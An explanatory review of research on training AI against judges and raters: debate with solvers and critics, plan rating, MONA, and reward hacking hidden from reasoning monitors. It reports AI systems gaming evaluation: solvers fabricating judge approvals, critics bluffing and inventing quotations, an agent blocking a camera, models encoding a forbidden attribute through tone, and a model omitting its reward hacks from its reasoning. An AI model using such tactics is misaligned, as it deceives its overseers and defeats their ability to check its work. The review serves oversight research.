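Without a critic, accuracy first rose well above its starting point, so training for approval did teach the policy some mathematics. Accuracy then peaked and declined while the reward kept rising and the judge's coefficient fell. With a critic, the coefficient stayed high for much longer, the reward rose less, and accuracy remained near its peak.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
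|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. That percentage is imprecise because the gap is under 5 points and the true-answer figure comes from a single run. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

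The stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer can't reliably find the baseline's peak without an answer key. With one, the developer could stop training there and end up only 2 points below debate.

Some of the stability could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues reduced the rate to keep two-player training stable, but they report no baseline with these settings. They did test whether the debaters had stopped learning by matching solvers and critics from different stages of training. The solver showed no clear improvement after about 40% of training, nor the critic after about 25%, and there was no sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

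### Impersonating the judge

The baseline solver learned blatant tricks, such as using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and inserting comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, this impersonation appeared in about 90% of its outputs, and by 60%, in nearly all.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The solver had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. It reasoned that any of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations of letters 1 to 7 could remain. After the count, it wrote "Easy win" and made up a series of approvals from the critic and the judge.

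The judge repeated the solver's steps and accepted 128. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed.

With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over a problem's wording, but this seldom won a majority of the verdicts.

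In most runs, the prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. The critic often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behavior.

Training also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistake, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Correct solutions were apparently an easier way to win than subtle deception, at least for a while. In the baseline, the solver began reward hacking after it had learned to ignore the prompt. As the team points out, a prompt is a mild test, and a model that has learned to deceive through training might be harder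 to correct.

### Persuasion generalizes easily

When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for the solver trained on the judge's verdicts. Tactics for persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while a mathematical method may work on only a few. If so, even a small number of training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits that it applies widely.

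The critic's training mattered more here than in the best-of-N experiments. Arcadia Alignment had found that an optimized critic helped almost no more than an ordinary prompted one. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, and the team concluded that the solver and critic must train together. This may be because reinforcement learning can find one strategy that gets past a fixed critic on every problem, which best-of-N cannot do. The experiments also used different models and tasks, which could account for the difference.

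Two attempts to make the judge's task easier without a critic failed. When the judge chose between two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, since the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. The researchers suspect that the format left the solver less room to reason.

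### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The standard judge could check many solutions by solving the problems itself. To make it rely more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues switched off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

With the judge's reasoning switched off, the solver without a critic hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With this rebuttal, training under the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal had made no difference under the standard judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without it. The quick failure without a critic is consistent with both sides of the dispute over judges, because switching off the reasoning reduced both the judge's skill and its lead over the policy.

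The arguments were often poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffing: it fabricated quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold or capitals. Its valid criticisms mostly identified copying mistakes. In the rebuttal, the solver also used capitals and accusations.

Yet the rebuttal seemed to draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics. In one debate, the solver had correctly solved *x^y* = *y^x* with *y* = ¾*x*. The critic found no error but urged the judge to scrutinize a derivative. After the solver explained why the derivative was right, the judge accepted the solution.

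The team also told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not stop it. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same. A solver can therefore learn to solve problems correctly from debates in which the critic lies.

This matters less for the intended use because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critiques, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work. They compare the critic to a motivated defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. For training, correct solutions need to survive the critiques more often than wrong ones.

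### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary experiments without word limits, that condition failed. The critic won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, which exploited the judge's preference for length. The solver's accuracy collapsed. If correct and wrong solutions lose equally often, they earn the same reward, and the solver has nothing to learn from.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. All three gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They attribute the imbalance partly to the order of play, because the solver must prepare for any attack before the critic can tailor one to the finished solution.

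The 150-word limit stops the critic from winning by writing more, but it may also rule out the critic's best argument, because a subtle error may take longer to explain. The limit applies only to the visible critique, so the critic can still reason privately at any length.

The judge seems to be another bottleneck. In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic with the true labels. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from it. A critic can therefore recognize an error and still fail to convince the judge, even though bluffs and capital letters sometimes work.

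Debate training also needs more steps to reach its peak. Because the same weights are trained for both roles, learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate models would avoid this interference but double the memory needed for the weights.

### An experiment in which the critic misled the judge

In a concurrent 2026 experiment without such tight limits, another team trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as both solver and critic on MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was a weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

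Training with a critic made the solver more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than training on the true answers. But the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the game, it agreed with the solution until the final turn, then denounced it when the solver could no longer reply.

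Here the critic got right answers rejected, whereas in most of the experiments so far, policies learned to get wrong answers accepted. The solver could still improve because the training algorithm compared several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive a higher reward on average, so training favours them even though the judge rejects most of them.

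Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two teams' results mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and easily judge solutions to them. They think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left room for improvement but weakened the model artificially. A critic reviewing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so bluffing may be its best strategy. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the policy's weights.

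The word limits are probably at least as important. When Kenton and colleagues removed them, their critic also overwhelmed the judge on the same hard problems and with the same capable models, so the harder task alone did not prevent judge hacking. The order of play may also have contributed, since the other team's critic always spoke last, while in DeepMind's longer game the solver did. But the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment and did not overwhelm the judge.

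The other team's results are preliminary. The published comparison used a single random seed, and with a stronger judge the different kinds of training gave similar accuracy. Even so, both experiments indicate that the solver can improve while the critic learns to mislead, though they differ in how much this harms the judge's accuracy.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a different version of debate, in which an estimator evaluates competing provers. They used long reading tasks with checkable answers and matched the rewards to the theory, but the incentives that the theory assumes broke down in training.

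### Beyond checkable mathematics

Developers would most need debate training for tasks such as open-ended research or judgments that weigh competing values. Arcadia Alignment defends starting with checkable tasks because a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on others. But a method that succeeds on checkable tasks may still fail on others. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped judges on programs and puzzles, and they likewise warn against assuming that their results extend to less clear-cut tasks.

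One reason for doubt is that in mathematics, a judge can redo a calculation and reject a bluff, however confident the critic sounds. Where a judge can't check arguments this way, Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or sycophantic arguments to be much harder to tell apart from sound ones. The weakened judge, which was unlikely to solve the problems itself, gives some idea of the effect, since its verdicts deteriorated faster than the standard judge's in the same game.

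The mathematical task may have been unusually poorly suited to debate, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer. After the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might still need to solve the whole problem. For a research proposal or an argument, where the reasoning itself matters, showing a serious flaw could be enough for the judge to decide.

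A developer would also find it harder to notice when training goes wrong. Some failures are visible without an answer key. A critic that wins nearly every debate is obvious from the reward, and anyone who reads the solver's outputs will notice it impersonating the judge. But a developer could detect the baseline's fall in accuracy only by checking against the true answers, since training seemed to be progressing steadily judging by the reward.

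In their post, Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This would catch errors that only the weaker judge misses, but not those that both miss, such as the invented refusals that also persuaded GPT-4.1 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

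## What the evidence implies for rating plans

*Plan rating* is a proposal for using capable AI to make plans, even though nobody can write an answer key for a plan before someone tries it. An AI describes a course of action, and either a person rates the description or a model does so by predicting what people would approve after careful thought. Someone then carries out a plan that rated well. The developer optimizes the AI for high ratings, either by picking the top-rated of many plans or by training on the ratings. The main attraction is that people can reject a harmful plan before it does any harm.

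### How plans differ from answers

In most experiments so far, the researchers had an answer key that the judge lacked, so they could count the judge's mistakes. If a hospital asks an AI for plans to shorten its waiting times, however, nobody can check the judge's rating of a plan until the hospital has tried it, perhaps for a year. Even then, a good plan may fail through bad luck or poor execution.

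The hospital also sees only the outcomes of the plans it adopts. If it considers 100 plans and adopts 20, of which 8 fail, it knows that 40% of its adopted plans failed, but it can't calculate the false positive rate, which also depends on how many of the 80 rejected plans would have failed. If 2 of them would have failed, the rater accepted 8 of 10 bad plans, or 80%. If 72 would have failed, the rater accepted 8 of 80, or 10%. To find out which, the hospital would have to carry out some plans it expects to fail.

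Many different plans may be acceptable, so making the judge commit to its own answer first cannot be used as a remedy. Plan quality is also a matter of degree, so a rater has to estimate it, and optimization then favors plans whose quality the rater overestimates.

The AI may also have facts that the rater lacks, such as the contents of thousands of patient records or the result of a calculation that went badly. Verified quotations helped judges who could not see a story, but a rater cannot check next year's waiting times against a quotation. An opposing model could point out what a plan omits if it has the same facts. The AI may also lack the facts to tell which plans will work, like the 2024 reading model that was given shortened passages. Training can then improve little except its arguments.

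### What selection does to quality

A simple statistical model shows what to expect from picking the top-rated plan. Let a plan's rating be its quality plus its persuasiveness, where persuasiveness is everything that raises the rating without making the plan better. Assume the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for persuasiveness. The rating's standard deviation is then √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24.

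The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated of 16 plans is rated about 3.95 points above average. Quality and persuasiveness share this gain in proportion to their variances of 1 and 4. The chosen plan is therefore about 0.8 points better than average and 3.2 points more persuasive.

Even in this model, more selection always raises quality, as with the independent noise that Gao and colleagues described. But selection is inefficient, because a perfect rater would have gained 1.77 points of quality from the same 16 plans, and misleading, because the winning plan's improvement looks five times as large as it is.

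Quality can fall if persuasiveness has a price. A plan may sound better because it promises more than the budget allows or leaves out a slow safety check. If the correlation between quality and persuasiveness is ρ, selection changes quality in proportion to

1 + 2ρ,

which is negative when ρ is below −0.5. In other words, selection makes plans worse once each extra point of persuasiveness costs more than a quarter of a point of quality on average. The table compares independence with a correlation of −0.75, at which each point costs 0.375.

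| | Change in quality | Change in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, best of 16 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Independent, best of 1,000 | +1.4 | +5.8 |
| Correlation −0.75, best of 16 | −0.6 | +3.1 |
| Correlation −0.75, best of 1,000 | −1.1 | +5.7 |

In general, the threshold is minus the standard deviation of the plans' quality divided by the standard deviation of their persuasiveness. So when plans differ more in persuasiveness, a weaker trade-off between the two is enough to make selection harmful.

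Rare but extreme persuasiveness (a heavy tail, in statistical terms) can also undo most of the gains. In the independent case, suppose one plan in 1,000 also contains a trick that adds 20 points to its rating whatever its quality. The top-rated of 100 plans is still about 1.0 points better than average, because a pool of 100 seldom contains the trick. With 1,000 plans the average gain falls to 0.6, and with 3,000 it falls to 0.4. By then a plan with the trick nearly always wins, so the rater is in effect choosing among the few plans that contain it. As long as the trick is unrelated to quality, selection can't push quality below the average of the original plans, but it can lose most of what milder selection had gained.

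In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, selection raised accuracy on one task and lowered it on another. A developer who rates plans would see the ratings rise in either case.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

The selection model treats persuasiveness as given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive some of it from the rater's lack of information. In their theory, an AI acts and produces a sequence of events *s* with true value *G*(*s*). The rater sees only some observations of those events, forms a belief about what happened, and judges by the average value under that belief, called *G*obs(*s*). When the rater compares two sequences, the probability of preferring the first is

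1 / (1 + e^(−β(difference in *G*obs))),

where β sets how consistently the rater picks the one that looks better. Given enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns *G*obs, and the AI learns to do what looks best.

The rater can be wrong in two directions. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which *G*obs exceeds *G*, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

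- *Deceptive inflation* means that the rater overestimates the AI's work more, and the work looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification* means that the rater underestimates the work less, but the work is worse, because the AI spent effort on making a good impression.

A theorem about RLHF compares the policy that looks best to evaluators, which RLHF prefers, with the policy that is truly best. If the preferred policy is not truly best, evaluators must on average overestimate its value more, underestimate it less, or both. This follows because average appearance minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The preferred policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its difference must be larger. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

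In both of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI installs software and the rater reads a log. In the first, the installation may fail, and the AI can add an instruction to hide error messages. A log with no errors could then mean that the AI hid a failure or that it never attempted the installation. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the AI learns to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default, and a rater who is too suspicious will assume the AI skipped it. The AI then learns to print a long log that nobody wants. Scepticism therefore has its own drawback, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss the next steps.

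The argument extends to plans because it requires only a true value and a rater's estimate of it. A hospital plan might omit a staffing problem, which would be inflation, or include so many reports and review meetings that little time remains for patients, which would be overjustification. Plan rating is probably harder than the case in the theorem because the planner writes the description that the rater sees. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's observations depend on events and not directly on what the AI tells the rater. They set aside cases such as an AI that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing.

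A developer could try to correct for what the rater can't see. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the learning method, and the AI learned the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not. In the failed case and in one of the successes, which they attribute to luck, the ratings did not contain enough information to determine the right policy. If two outcomes look identical to the rater, collecting more ratings can't reveal which one the rater would prefer. The correction also requires knowing what people believe when they read a log, although the researchers prove that small errors about this do little harm when the ratings otherwise contain enough information.

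### Whether an AI should aim at ratings

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more basic objection in an essay titled *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. A developer who wants diamonds might build an AI that wants diamonds, or an AI that wants to find plans that a grader scores highly for making diamonds. Turner argues that the second AI does not share the developer's goal, even if the grader is excellent. For that AI, a plan that fools the grader is as good as a plan that works, so it has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

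An AI that wants diamonds would also estimate how many diamonds each plan will produce. Its estimates might be poor, but it would have no reason to inflate them, because that would not get it any diamonds. Similarly, someone who wants a million dollars has no use for a plan that only convinces them they have it. Turner concludes that developers should try to give an AI the goal itself and let it use evaluations as a tool. Otherwise the grader has to withstand a system that searches for its errors and may be more capable than it is.

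One reply is that some optimization against evaluations is unavoidable. If people have never done a task, an AI can't learn it by imitation, and if trial and error is too dangerous, it can't learn by practice either. It then has to compare imagined plans using a learned estimate of their value, as Go programs do when they search for a move. The analogy is imperfect because Go programs correct their estimates using the results of millions of finished games, whereas the hospital might get one result a year.

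Another reply is that evaluations only need to be correct for the plans an AI proposes, not for every plan it could conceive. A limited search might never find the plans that would fool the grader. Critics of plan rating answer that safety then depends on a restraint the AI has no interest of its own in keeping. If the search becomes more powerful or the restraint fails, nothing else prevents the AI from exploiting the grader.

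People also disagree about whether AI assistants could help the rater. Supporters argue that if a planner can learn to devise plans more complex than any in its training, an assistant could perhaps learn to evaluate them. Sceptics respond that nobody can safely collect examples of the most dangerous plans to train an assistant on. The debate experiments offer some support to both sides. A critic kept a judge reliable for much longer, but only when the critic trained along with the solver and under a word limit.

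Much depends on whether training on ratings produces an AI that wants high ratings, which the experiments can't show. They measure what a policy does, and a policy might write convincing wrong answers without representing the judge's approval as a goal. Best-of-N selection will still favour plans that exploit the rater even if the planner doesn't aim for high ratings, because the developer picks the plan with the highest rating.

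### Approval instead of outcomes

If ratings are this easy to exploit, a developer might prefer to reward an AI for what its plans achieve. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that this carries a different risk, because an AI rewarded for eventual results may find a strategy that scores well in a way no human understands, including one that corrupts the measurement of those results. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. However, Go has a perfectly specified goal. When the measure of success is flawed, a baffling strategy could be brilliant or could be exploiting the flaw, and people may not be able to tell which.

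MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, the AI chooses each action to maximize only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base it on what actually happened. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The idea is close to the "approval-directed agents" that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014.

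Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. They gave a MONA agent and an ordinary agent the same rewards, so the two differed only in whether later rewards influenced the training of earlier steps.

- **Writing tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which those tests graded. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs did badly on better, hidden tests. The MONA model earned less reward and wrote better programs.
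- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly. The ordinary model learned to signal it through tone. In one case it described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality.
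- **Pushing blocks.** In a simple grid, the agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one of the blocks and then pushed both in for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The benefit disappeared when outcomes influenced approval. In a variant of the loan task, approval depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The AI again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. This is a problem for the obvious way to improve a rater, training it on how earlier plans turned out. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that sets the approval. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and so reward a trick the overseer missed.

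MONA supports rewarding approval rather than outcomes, but it protects a plan rater less than it may seem to. It removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the AI still has an incentive to make a rater believe that an action will go well. They classify sycophancy as a single-step trick that MONA cannot fix. If a person reads a whole plan and gives it one rating, the plan is a single step. They advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which might be small for a very capable planner. They also warn that letting the AI explain an action before the overseer rates it could make single-step tricks more likely, and a written plan is mostly such explanation.

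MONA also has a drawback. An AI trained this way would probably not learn a strategy like AlphaGo's move 37, because no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Research ideas are among the few kinds of plan that people have rated, carried out and rated again. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang used ideas from an earlier study in which experts had scored proposals by researchers and by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI system's ideas had already gone through some selection. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

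Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each person's preferred topics. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores on a ten-point scale:

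| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas went from scoring higher to scoring lower, though the final differences could be due to chance when each idea is counted once. The larger drop firmly shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

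The early scores also did little to predict which ideas would do well. Expected effectiveness correlated with the later effectiveness score at 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32. The selection example above uses a correlation of 0.45 between ratings and quality, so it may overstate how accurate real raters are. The samples are too small to be sure, since a correlation across 24 ideas has a standard error of about 0.2. Noise in the later reviews would also have weakened the correlations.

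Differences in how the researchers carried out the projects explain little, since reviewers judged the two groups about equally faithful to the original ideas and about equally good in their code. Some AI ideas suffered because they were impractical. Six of them called for studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of the six had impressed an early reviewer because it promised an analysis with native speakers. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions.

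The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation: a plan's description can win approval partly because the rater assumes the plan will succeed, even if the description makes no false argument. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards they looked at the results, and also noticed missing comparisons, weak metrics and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned before. One AI proposal had relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

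This is the closest evidence on plan rating, but it doesn't isolate the effect of optimization. The study had no comparison group of unselected AI ideas, so the gap could come from the tournament, from Claude's fluent writing or from something else that makes its ideas look promising. The later scores were also expert judgments, although of papers with real results. A study that isolated the effect would take plans from one AI with and without optimization against a rater, carry out a random sample of each, and compare how well they worked.

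### Research plans trained against a rubric

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to write research plans that were rated higher, but nobody carried out the plans. A language model extracted a research goal from each published paper, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model being trained, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, saw only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A fixed copy of the original model graded the plan. It counted a requirement as met if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus a penalty for breaking the format.

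The requirements gave the grader information that the policy lacked. Because someone had already finished the research, this setup was closer to having an answer key than a hospital would be. With a smaller policy, training on both the requirements and the general guidelines raised the share of requirements met from 12.0% to 29.7%, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. Training on the guidelines alone raised it only to 20.9%.

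To test the main model, 25 machine-learning experts compared its plans with the original model's on 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3. The separate criteria show what had changed:

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
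| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The grader in training had no direct contact with these experts, so their preference is good evidence that the plans improved in ways other people value. Their predictions of better results deserve less weight, because experts in the study by Si and colleagues also predicted better results from AI ideas, and the experiments did not confirm those predictions. The plans here also became less feasible, which is one of the problems people found when they tried the AI ideas in that study.

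The grader probably caused the extra complexity. During training, its scores for the plans' economy of cost and effort rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, which took no part in the training, fell. After about 120 training steps, their overall scores also diverged, with the grader's still rising. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the grader. The experts judged plans from the model at step 100, before the overall scores diverged.

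Stopping at the right point required a stronger grader. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the developer of the most capable model would not have one and would need human experts instead. Even a jury of three frontier models agreed only modestly with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites similar findings about model reviewers, which focus on technical validity and give novelty less weight than experts do. A rater that predicts human approval could inherit such a bias, which a planner could then exploit.

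### Rating the reasoning as well as the plan

An AI's description of its plan may omit information the AI has, so a rater might also want to read the reasoning the AI wrote before choosing the plan. That reasoning could reveal doubts or a shortcut that the description does not mention. But if the rating depends on the reasoning, the AI has an incentive to leave these out of its reasoning too.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's longer safety report. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.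 The share of reward hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks grew as fast as those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The experiment was small, unconnected to any released model, and involved reward hacking, not plans.

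Models can hide information even without such a penalty. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, probably because it already tended not to mention it before training. Keeping the reasoning out of the rating therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete, but it does avoid training the AI to censor its reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

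The same incentive applies to the plan itself, and there a developer can't avoid it, because the rater scores the plan's description. If a rater marks down the hospital's plan for admitting that two wards may be short of nurses, the AI can raise its score by fixing the shortage or by not mentioning it. Unless the rater knows about the wards from another source, they can't tell these apart, so both raise the score equally, and leaving out the shortage is usually easier than fixing it.
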